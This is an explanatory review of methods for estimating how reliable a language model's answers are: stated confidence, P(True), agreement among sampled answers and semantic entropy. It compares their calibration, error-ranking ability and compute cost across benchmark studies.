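Tian and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 school science questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. A correct answer can be worded differently from the answer key, so they used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to check whether the two meant the same thing. The table shows their results for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

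| Method | TriviaQA: ECE | SciQ: ECE | TruthfulQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUC | SciQ: AUC | TruthfulQA: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 | 0.869 | 0.752 | 0.418 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 | 0.826 | 0.677 | 0.384 |
| One number, same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 | 0.879 | 0.744 | 0.545 |
| One number, second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 | 0.855 | 0.677 | 0.483 |
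| Four guesses, same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 | 0.896 | 0.763 | 0.455 |
| Phrases, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 | 0.884 | 0.703 | 0.503 |
| Phrases, measured values | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 | 0.878 | 0.674 | 0.492 |

Asking the model for a single confidence number in the same reply as its answer halved the calibration error on TriviaQA compared with using the answer probability, but helped much less on SciQ. Asking for four guesses reduced the error on SciQ to a quarter. On all three datasets, asking for one number in a second turn was worse than asking for it along with the answer.

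Tian and colleagues estimated the "answer probability" in this comparison from agreement among ten sampled answers, because the service did not provide token probabilities. Stated confidence from a single reply was therefore compared with a measure that used ten. Doubling the samples to twenty did not meaningfully improve the calibration of agreement. They also estimated P(True) from repeated replies, which reduces some of P(True)'s ability to rank answers, so the table provides little evidence about P(True) read directly from token probabilities.

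Their AUC is the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the answers a system keeps against the share it keeps, not AUROC. If the ranking is random, accuracy stays about the same however many answers the system discards, so the AUC equals the model's overall accuracy instead of 0.5. A method can therefore raise its AUC by producing more right answers as well as by ranking them better. On TriviaQA and SciQ, a single stated confidence and agreement among samples had nearly the same AUC. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence was clearly ahead, perhaps because a model that has learned a common misconception repeats it across samples, which produces high agreement on a wrong answer.

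Most of the advantage on the first two sets came from the scale of the numbers. After temperature scaling, the Brier scores on SciQ were 0.223 for agreement, 0.214 for one stated number and 0.209 for four guesses. On TriviaQA they were all between 0.138 and 0.144. A developer with enough graded questions to fit the scaling would have got similarly accurate scores from any of the three methods, but asking for a number instead of measuring agreement would have saved nine calls per question.

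The other models' results were less uniform. GPT-4's error on TriviaQA fell from 0.078 with agreement to 0.024 with one stated number, and its AUC hardly changed. Claude 1's error on TriviaQA was also lower with a stated number, but its AUC dropped from 0.915 to 0.839, and on SciQ the stated number was worse on both measures. Llama 2's AUC fell similarly. Claude 2 improved on Claude 1 and stated its confidence about as well as GPT-3.5.

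### Harder tasks, the same generation of models

Xiong and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They asked five models to answer eight sets of questions, covering common sense, arithmetic, dates, counting, law and business ethics, and to state their confidence in each answer. The models mostly gave numbers between 80% and 100%, usually multiples of five, whether their answers were right or wrong. The table shows averages over the eight sets.

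| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

GPT-4 was far better calibrated than the others, but its stated confidence still separated correct from incorrect answers only modestly better than chance. Token probabilities would not have solved the problem. For GPT-3, Xiong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.605 with token probabilities and 0.522 with stated confidence, a gap they call narrow, and both scores are too low to be much use for finding errors.

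No prompt was best in every case. The fresh session had the most consistent advantage with GPT-4, while asking for several guesses worked best with GPT-3.5. Telling the model that it was "confident" or "cautious" made little difference.

Some prompts improved calibration without making stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its errors could not be identified from its confidence because every answer had the same score. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same problems from 28% to 80%, bringing it closer to the model's confidence, which stayed high. This cut ECE from 0.66 to 0.10, but AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55.

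Tian and colleagues' results conflict with these less than the papers' titles suggest. For GPT-3.5, they report an ECE of 0.389 on TruthfulQA, about the same as Xiong and colleagues' average of 0.377. The model's stated confidence was well calibrated on trivia, which it mostly answered correctly, but badly calibrated wherever it made many mistakes. Tian and colleagues also measured ranking with an AUC that rises with accuracy, so their high values on TriviaQA don't contradict Xiong and colleagues' low AUROCs.

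### Recent models on answerable questions

Stated confidence still does well on trivia. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 TriviaQA questions and had them state their confidence with each answer. The ECE was 0.029 for DeepSeek and 0.048 for Sonnet, and the AUROCs were 0.956 and 0.937. Scoring each answer by its agreement with three further answers gave AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790. The models made nine and eight errors, so these AUROCs are imprecise, and agreement with three answers is a very coarse measure.

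They also asked for the confidence in a second call and labeled the result P(True). This was also a number the model wrote, because they had no token probabilities. Both models were less well calibrated in the second call than when they gave their confidence in the same reply as the answer, as was GPT-3.5. Sonnet, however, ranked its answers slightly better in the second call. DeepSeek was underconfident there, with an average confidence of 78% when 91% of its answers were right.

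ffrench-Constant and colleagues built ConfidenceBench to make such success harder. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. Fifty require spatial reasoning and fifty precise calculation. Another fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known text, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The last fifty are "unknowable" without having been present, for example the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, and a human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question.

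The main measure is the Brier score. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% scores 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best with 0.103, just ahead of the human at 0.105. Five of the fifteen models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a fairer baseline than the random guesser is a model that has the same accuracy a and always states a as its confidence. The last column of the table gives its score, a(1 − a).

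| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if confidence always equalled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
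| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, twelve of the fifteen models stated numbers more useful than a constant. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of them, although it did worse than the random guesser. Claude Opus 4.6's numbers were more useful than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, since it reached the same Brier score with fewer right answers. Claude Opus 4.6 also used the whole range of confidence instead of only the top, and its answers were right more often at each higher level.

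These gains partly reflect the mixture of questions. A model can earn a good score by recognising that nobody could know the colour of the kiosk and that a calculation is routine, even if it can't tell which of its calculations are wrong. A customer-service system that receives only one kind of question would benefit less from distinguishing kinds of question. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report accuracy and the average gap between confidence and accuracy for each kind of question, but not AUROC.

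Larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, and GPT-5 did better with standard or high reasoning effort than with low. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than both of the older Gemini 2.5 models. Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made slightly more false factual claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Those cases concern how the model presents its answers, which can differ from the number it gives when a user asks for one.

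### Very hard questions

Stated confidence is much less reliable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Models have to give a confidence with each answer, and the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports a calibration error next to accuracy. It is a root-mean-square version of ECE:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \big(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big)^2}$$

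Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so this error is never smaller than ECE for the same bins. When the test came out in early 2025, models typically had errors above 80 percentage points and accuracies below 10%. Han (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that those two reasoning models had much lower errors than their predecessors. The top entry on the leaderboard now has an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39 points.

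Much of this improvement could come from accuracy alone. A model that stated full confidence in every answer would have an error of 100 points minus its accuracy. For the top entry that would be 45 points, not much worse than its actual error of 39. Two models with almost the same accuracy can also differ greatly in how far a user should trust their stated confidence. The second and third entries are both about 46% accurate, so full confidence in every answer would give each an error of about 54, but their actual errors are 20 and 51.

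The way contributors chose questions exaggerates the problem, at least for older models. They could submit a short-answer question only if several leading models had got it wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated model states 80% confidence in ten answers and gets eight right. Only the two failures can enter the test, where the model will appear 80% confident and 0% accurate. The effect should be weaker for newer models that weren't used to select the questions.

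Errors in the answer key also make a model look overconfident. FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Meyer and colleagues had the same problem in their trivia test, where automatic marking rejected four correct answers from DeepSeek and three from Sonnet. Correcting these marks substantially improved both models' measured calibration.

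Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench, but on Humanity's Last Exam it had an accuracy of 34% and a calibration error of 46 points, according to the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*. People show a similar "hard-easy effect": they are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the simplest explanation is statistical. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it changes less than accuracy does between an easy test and a hard one, so it looks too high on the hard test. A correction fitted on easy questions may therefore fail on harder ones.

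Open problems in mathematics are harder still. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that, by its own estimate, it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each before the main attempt, so these numbers are forecasts rather than confidence in a finished answer. Excluding problems that were already solved or badly posed left 87.

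The model's average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine of the problems, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas a forecast of 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. The ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled four of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. With only nine successes, the AUROC could easily be inaccurate. Selection also contributed to the overconfidence, because the list contained only problems the model had rated highly, including any it had overrated. A mathematician could still have used the forecasts to decide which problems to try first.

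### Where the number tells the user little

In other tasks, stated confidence does not even rank right answers above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could attribute answers to writers of different ages. For five of them, stated confidence either gave no information about which attributions were right or tended to be higher for the wrong ones. Average confidence differed widely and consistently between models, so the number depended mainly on the model. The task is narrow, but developers who send a question to several models and keep the most confident answer may just be choosing the model that habitually states the highest numbers.

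How well stated confidence is calibrated also depends on the language of the question. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities on AfriMMLU, a version of the MMLU test in African languages. In English the two were about equally well calibrated. In the African languages the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, and stated confidence was worse calibrated in six of the seven models. The gap remained on questions where both prompts led to the same answer, so different answers don't explain it. Stated confidence also ranked answers less well in both English and the African languages, and the models more often wrote replies from which the researchers' program could not extract an answer. Developers who serve speakers of these languages should use token probabilities if they can get them, though with an ECE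 of 0.429 those probabilities can't be taken at face value either.

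## Sampling several answers and measuring agreement

P(True) and stated confidence both depend on how well a model evaluates its own answer. A user can avoid relying on that evaluation by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of asking what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. A model may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one try and then answer KRAS G12D on the next. Either answer would look plausible alone, but the difference between them shows that the model's answer depends partly on chance.

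If a question has only one right answer, disagreement also limits how accurate the samples can be. When the most common answer makes up 40% of the samples, at most 40% of them are right. Users can calculate this limit without an answer key, token probabilities or graded examples, and it holds however confident the model sounds. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because ten identical answers can all be wrong.

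### Agreement and semantic entropy

Both scores start from the same K samples, sorted into groups with the same meaning. If group c contains n_c samples, agreement is the largest n_c divided by K. Semantic entropy measures how the samples spread over all the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where p_c is the probability of group c. The entropy is zero if every sample means the same thing. When each sample counts equally, it reaches its maximum, ln K, if no two samples match.

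Farquhar and colleagues estimate p_c in two ways. Their main version adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group, after adjusting for length, and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. A "discrete" version uses the fraction of samples in each group, p_c = n_c/K. It needs only the sampled text, and it performed about as well.

Suppose a model answers the question "Which city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?" ten times. The right answer is St. Louis.

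| Meaning | Sampled answers | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis | "St. Louis" (three times), "It was St. Louis", "The host was St. Louis", "St. Louis hosted them" | 6 | 0.6 |
| Chicago | "Chicago" (twice), "It was Chicago" | 3 | 0.3 |
| Paris | "Paris" | 1 | 0.1 |

The agreement on St. Louis is 0.6. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

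compared with a maximum of ln 10, or 2.30. Without the grouping, a program would find seven different strings. Agreement would fall to 0.3 and entropy would rise to 1.83, so the model would seem far less sure of the city than it is.

Unlike agreement, entropy depends on how the less common answers are distributed. Agreement would be 0.6 whether the four answers other than St. Louis were all Chicago or four different cities, but entropy would be 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

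Entropy also describes the question as a whole, whereas agreement can describe a single answer. If a user received "Chicago", that answer's agreement would be 0.3, but the entropy would be 0.90 whichever answer the user received. Farquhar and colleagues therefore generate one extra answer at a low temperature (the setting that controls how random the samples are) and use the entropy of the other samples to predict whether that answer is right.

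Entropy has no natural scale from 0 to 1. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, converts it with

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{SE}}{\ln K}$$

which gives 0.61 here. Nothing in the formula ensures that answers with this score are right 61% of the time. The same is true of agreement, so a developer has to check the calibration of both on graded questions.

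### Deciding which answers match

The grouping step needs a rule for when two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues group two answers together if each entails the other, given the question. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. As replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other, though "Paris" alone entails nothing. Their program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. They used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

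Mistakes in grouping the answers produce false alarms or missed errors. In one example, the question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave the date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The program put them in separate groups, so the entropy was high, although the person asking probably wouldn't care about the exact day. If the program merges answers that differ in meaning, the entropy is too low.

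Short answers are easier to match. Voss removes capitals, commas and currency signs, rounds numbers to four decimal places, and counts two answers as equal if the resulting strings are identical.

### The reference comparison

Farquhar and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five tasks, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and school arithmetic. Each task had 400 test questions, and there were 30 combinations of model and task. The models answered in one sentence, without a source text. The table shows the average AUROC.

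| Method | What it used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Ten samples in the prompt and up to 20 graded examples | 0.698 |
| Plain entropy | Ten samples, without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state | 400 graded examples for training | 0.687 |

P(True) did worse than semantic entropy despite using more information. Its prompt listed all ten sampled answers before asking about one of them, and it included solved examples from the same task, which semantic entropy did not use. P(True) also took at least as much compute, because the model had to write the ten answers first. The experiment did not test P(True) without samples in the prompt, which takes much less compute.

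The gain of 0.10 came from grouping the answers by meaning. Plain entropy also used repeated samples, but it ranked answers no better than P(True) did. The gain should be smaller when answers are single words or numbers, since those leave less room for paraphrase.

Semantic entropy was also steady, with an average AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might become more competitive in very capable models. Their largest model, LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters, is now old, so their ranking of the methods may not hold for current systems.

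### Questions about tables

Voss compared the methods on 2,000 questions about tables from Wikipedia. Besides sampling, the study tried another way of getting several answers. It wrote the same table in four computer formats (Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV), asked the question once with each, and measured how often the answers matched. The results for Llama-3.3-70B were:

| Method | Calls | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
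|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 69.0% | 0.302 | 0.522 |
| P(True) | 2 | 71.6% | 0.281 | 0.568 |
| Agreement across four formats | 4 | 69.6% | 0.169 | 0.737 |
| Agreement among five samples | 5 | 80.4% | 0.096 | 0.752 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 5 | 80.4% | 0.087 | 0.753 |

Llama's stated confidence averaged 98.5% and hardly varied, so it was close to useless for finding errors. Agreement among samples worked much better, and semantic entropy added nothing to it. That makes sense, since the answers were short and five samples can't form many groups.

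The accuracy column shows that the methods scored different answers. Sampling used the most common of the five answers, which was right 80% of the time. The higher accuracy alone would have improved calibration. If Llama had kept stating 98.5% while getting 80.4% right, its ECE would have been about 0.18 instead of 0.30, so over half of the improvement may come from better answers. The prompt may partly explain the higher accuracy, since the sampling prompt did not ask for a confidence number. When the prompt did ask for one, taking the most common answer across the four formats hardly raised accuracy.

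Voss describes the P(True) score as the model's self-assessed probability in a second turn, which could mean a number the model wrote instead of the probability it assigned to a token. The result is therefore weak evidence about P(True) when it is read directly from the token probability.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stated confidence did better than agreement across formats, with an AUROC of 0.812 compared with 0.776. P(True) scored 0.507. Gemini's stated confidence averaged 89% and varied more. The gap between its confidence in right and wrong answers was 0.22, compared with 0.03 for Llama. Stated confidence worked well for this model, although Voss concludes that it does not work for questions about tables.

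On TableBench, a harder set of 836 questions about tables, sampling had the highest AUROC for all three models that took every test.

| Model | Stated confidence | P(True) | Agreement across formats | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.697 | 0.624 | 0.776 | 0.854 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.747 | 0.699 | 0.776 | 0.828 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.756 | 0.423 | 0.794 | 0.814 |

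Sampling took five times as many calls as stated confidence and beat it by 0.16 for Llama but only 0.06 for Gemini. Gemini's P(True) was worse than chance, as it tended to be higher for wrong answers than for correct ones. P(True) was still better calibrated than Gemini's stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.179 compared with 0.316.

Agreement scores can bunch at the top of the scale, much as stated confidence can. On the Wikipedia tables, DeepSeek-V3 gave the same answer in all four formats for 61% of the questions, so those answers all tied for the highest score, and the AUROC was about 0.75. On TableBench, only 29% of the questions produced four matching answers, and the AUROC was 0.85. A developer with easy questions should therefore expect many ties from a handful of samples.

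### Long answers

Two long replies rarely match as a whole, even if they agree on most facts. Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by checking one claim at a time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other biographical material online, and labelled 150 claims from them as true or false. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Break the biography into separate factual claims.
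2. Have a model write questions to which each claim would be an answer.
3. Put each question to the original model three times.
4. Group the three new answers and the original claim by meaning, compute the entropy, and average it over the questions for that claim.

This avoids matching up whole biographies, which may cover different facts in a different order. It ranked the claims better than asking the model whether each was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs. However, discarding the most doubtful 20% of claims left a slightly more accurate set with P(True). The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because every question about every claim requires three more answers.

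When long answers end in a single conclusion, as many do, only the conclusions need to match. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* applies this to science and mathematics questions, using 685,000 responses from 12 instruction-tuned and reasoning models. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple word problems to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models answered each prompt ten times. A follow-up prompt extracted the final number or verdict, and each response was scored by the share of the other responses that reached the same conclusion.

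Agreement was the only well-calibrated method of the four in the benchmark. P(True) and stated confidence scores mostly clustered at high values, although the stated confidence of OpenAI's gpt-oss models tracked correctness somewhat better on the hardest questions. The fourth method multiplied together the confidence for each token, so its scores fell towards zero as answers grew longer.

The benchmark is strong evidence that agreement remains calibrated when each answer involves many steps of reasoning. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because the researchers judged the methods by calibration rather than AUROC. The multiple-choice format may also have made agreement look better than it is. The models judged each of the four options separately, so ten correct rejections of an absurd option count as ten right answers with full confidence. Users would more often ask open questions, and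 an essay or a business plan has no final number to extract.

### Errors that the model repeats

The main objection to sampling is that it misses errors the model makes every time. If a model has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney, it may say so in all ten samples. Agreement is then 1 and semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a fact it knows well. Drawing a hundred samples would make the score more precise but wouldn't reveal the error. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and say their method detects "confabulations", meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

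A short calculation shows how much these errors can cost. Let r be the share of wrong answers for which all the samples agree. A right answer can at best tie with such an error, and a tie counts half in AUROC. Even if the score ranks every other pair correctly,

$$\text{AUROC} \le (1 - r) + \tfrac{1}{2} r = 1 - \tfrac{r}{2}$$

If 40% of a model's errors are unanimous, no score based only on disagreement can have an AUROC above 0.80. An average AUROC of 0.790 therefore means that, on average, at most 42% of the errors in the reference comparison were unanimous. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' view that arbitrary errors were a large part of the total for those models and questions. A stronger model may make fewer errors overall but have a larger share that are unanimous, so the share has to be measured again for each model.

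TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so it is a natural place to look for repeated errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that semantic entropy performs close to chance on this benchmark, with an AUROC of only 0.58 for Qwen2-7B and 0.55 for Mistral-7B.

This test's design makes it hard to say how much of the failure comes from repetition. The researchers supplied both correct and incorrect answers to each question instead of having the models write them. Semantic entropy in its original form depends only on the question, so it gives every answer to the same question the same score. On data like these, it would stay near 0.5 even for a model that never repeated an error. A fairer test would have the model answer each question once and check whether entropy is higher for the questions it gets wrong.

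There is little evidence that self-evaluation catches errors that sampling misses, although a model could repeat a false answer and still reject it when asked directly. In the same test, P(True) scored 0.64 with Qwen2-7B and 0.53 with Mistral-7B, slightly better than semantic entropy for one model and slightly worse for the other. In a second comparison by Cho and colleagues, P(True) scored 0.48 with Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA. It scored 0.93 to 0.95 on three sets of ordinary questions, so the method worked for this model except when the wrong answers were popular misconceptions. The high scores were probably also partly due to the use of supplied answers, which are easier for a model to judge than its own.

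Phalod's results for P(True) on TruthfulQA also support this conclusion, although GPT-3.5's stated confidence beat agreement on that benchmark in Tian and colleagues' tests. Sampling and self-evaluation both depend on the model's training, so a falsehood learned in training can distort both estimates.

A model's internal states may still contain information that an answer is false. Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal states of the same two models, and it separated correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.92. But the classifier needed graded examples, and one trained on TruthfulQA alone did poorly on other questions. For someone who can see only the prompt and the reply, checking the answer against a reliable source is a safer way to find a repeated error.

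### What decides which method ranks best

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 ways of estimating uncertainty on trivia, school mathematics and short programming tasks. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, two relatives of agreement had the best average rank over seven measures of ranking and calibration. Both compare every pair of samples and allow partial matches. The first, called Deg, depends on the average similarity

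$$\frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_{ij}$$

where w_ij is the similarity of samples i and j, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same meaning. If every pair in the Olympics example counts as either 0 or 1, the result is (36 + 9 + 1)/100, or 0.46. The second, EigV, estimates the number of different meanings, which is 3 in that example. Partial matches help with cases such as "1998" and "1 October 1998", which could receive a similarity between 0 and 1 instead of landing in separate groups.

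The average rank hides large differences between models. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA for the four open models.

| Model | Stated confidence | P(True) | Probability of the answer | Semantic entropy | Deg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

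P(True) was the best of these methods for Qwen3-4B and no better than chance for Llama-3.2-3B. The answer's own probability did almost as well as P(True) for Qwen3-4B and needed no extra computation. Semantic entropy varied much less, from 0.70 to 0.81. Sampling is therefore preferable when the methods can't be tested first, though testing may show that a single extra call does better.

Model size doesn't predict which case applies. P(True) was much better in the larger Qwen3 model than in the smaller one, as the earlier studies would suggest, but it was no better in the larger of the two Llama models. All four models are very small by current standards. In Meyer and colleagues' small test of newer systems, stated confidence ranked trivia answers better than agreement did.

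The ranking of methods can reverse between tasks, even for the same model. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote short Python programs, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.70 and stated confidence 0.66, while semantic entropy had 0.53 and Deg 0.55. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. A likely reason is that two programs can do the same thing with quite different code, and a tool for comparing sentences may not recognise them as equivalent. Running the programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs would be a better test of agreement. For Llama-3.2-1B, however, Deg still led on code with 0.61, and P(True) fell to 0.36. All these figures are imprecise because the set has only 164 problems.

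A developer can find out which situation applies by drawing ten samples for each of a few hundred graded questions and looking at the wrong answers. If the samples usually differ when the model is wrong, low agreement will flag most of its errors. If they are usually identical, more samples won't help, and the money is better spent on looking answers up. In the same trial, the developer can also collect a stated confidence and P(True) for the answer the system would show. All the methods then score the same answers, so their AUROCs are directly comparable.

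## What each estimate costs, and what long reasoning changes

Such a trial shows which score ranks best, but the best score may cost more than it is worth. Developers pay for the tokens a model reads and, usually at a higher rate, for the tokens it writes. Writing is also slower, because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to produce its reply one token at a time.

### Counting tokens

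The table is based on a 200-token question, a 100-token answer and a 50-token prompt that asks for a rating. It shows how much computation each method adds to that needed for the answer itself. The last column is for a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer but gives its rating immediately.

| Method | Extra tokens read | Extra tokens written | Extra tokens written, with reasoning |
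|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the same reply | up to 50 | about 5 | about 5 |
| Number in a second call | 350 | about 5 | about 5 |
| P(True) | 350 | 1 | 1 |
| One further sample | 200 | 100 | 5,100 |
| Nine further samples | 1,800 | 900 | 45,900 |

Suppose a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads. P(True) then adds about half the price of a short answer, and nine further samples add nine times the price. With a reasoning model, the samples still add nine times the answer's price, but P(True) adds only 1.4% of it.

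This saves compute only if the model can judge its answer without reasoning, which Qwen3-8B did well only with its reasoning mode off. If the model also writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning to judge its answer, judging takes about as much compute as generating another sample.

A second call takes less computation if the service has stored the results of processing the first prompt and can reuse them, which requires the new prompt to begin with exactly the same text. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, designed their check to use this. They leave the question, reasoning and answer unchanged and add a rating prompt of about 20 tokens, so the model has to process only those tokens and write one more. A check in a fresh session loses most of this saving because its prompt begins differently.

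The methods also differ in how long the user waits. At 100 tokens per second, a reasoned answer of 5,100 tokens takes 51 seconds. Nine more samples can run in parallel with it, so the user waits only for the longest of the ten. A judge that reasons can't start until the answer is finished, and adds about 50 seconds. A second sample and a reasoning judge each require one extra long reply, but the second sample gives a result sooner.

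Published cost ratings leave out most of these differences. Ou and colleagues call a method low-cost if it needs at most one model call, medium-cost if it needs several, and high-cost if it requires training or several models. A method that draws two samples is therefore rated medium-cost, as is one that draws ten, and the length of each reply doesn't affect the rating.

### One stated number or several samples

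Del and colleagues measured how extra samples affect uncertainty estimates in the open reasoning models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Their 17 tasks covered mathematics, other STEM subjects, and a group they call humanities, which includes law and business. Most of the questions were multiple-choice. The models answered every question ten times and stated a confidence with each answer. The researchers then repeatedly drew smaller sets from these ten answers to estimate how well each score would perform with fewer samples.

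With several samples, the score applies to the most common answer. Stated confidence is the average of the confidence values given with that answer, and the combined score is the plain average of stated confidence and agreement. The table shows AUROC averaged over models and tasks.

| Score | Samples | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
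| Stated confidence | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With equal numbers of samples, stated confidence beat agreement on average in all three fields. Agreement among eight samples did beat a single stated confidence in all three, but it took eight times the computation, and in STEM the advantage was only 0.017.

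Agreement did better on a few individual tasks. It led at every sample count on law questions and on AIME, a set of 60 competition mathematics problems, and with eight samples it was also slightly ahead in physics and engineering. The gap was large on AIME, where agreement scored 0.826 and stated confidence 0.672 with two samples.

This exception is uncertain because 60 problems produce few errors to rank. It also appeared in only two of the three models. In the third, DeepSeek-R1-8B, stated confidence did slightly better than agreement. The prompt also contributed to the exception, since a simpler request for confidence substantially improved stated confidence on AIME.

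AIME has a large effect on the mathematics averages because they cover only three tasks. On the other two, a single stated number and agreement among eight samples both average about 0.74, so a developer with ordinary mathematics questions would gain almost nothing by using eight-sample agreement instead.

Long reasoning may itself make agreement between sampled answers a less useful estimate of uncertainty. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort and compared the scores at equal token budgets. Agreement ranked answers much less well at high effort, while stated confidence still ranked them well. A model that has already considered and rejected several solutions in one chain of reasoning may settle on the same answer each time, right or wrong, so sampling would reveal less of its uncertainty.

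### Why combining the two scores works

On average, the combined score from two samples beat either score alone from eight samples in every field. In the running example, using two samples instead of eight means writing 5,100 extra tokens rather than 35,700. Without AIME, the combined score from two samples is only slightly ahead in mathematics, averaging 0.816 compared with 0.812 for stated confidence from eight.

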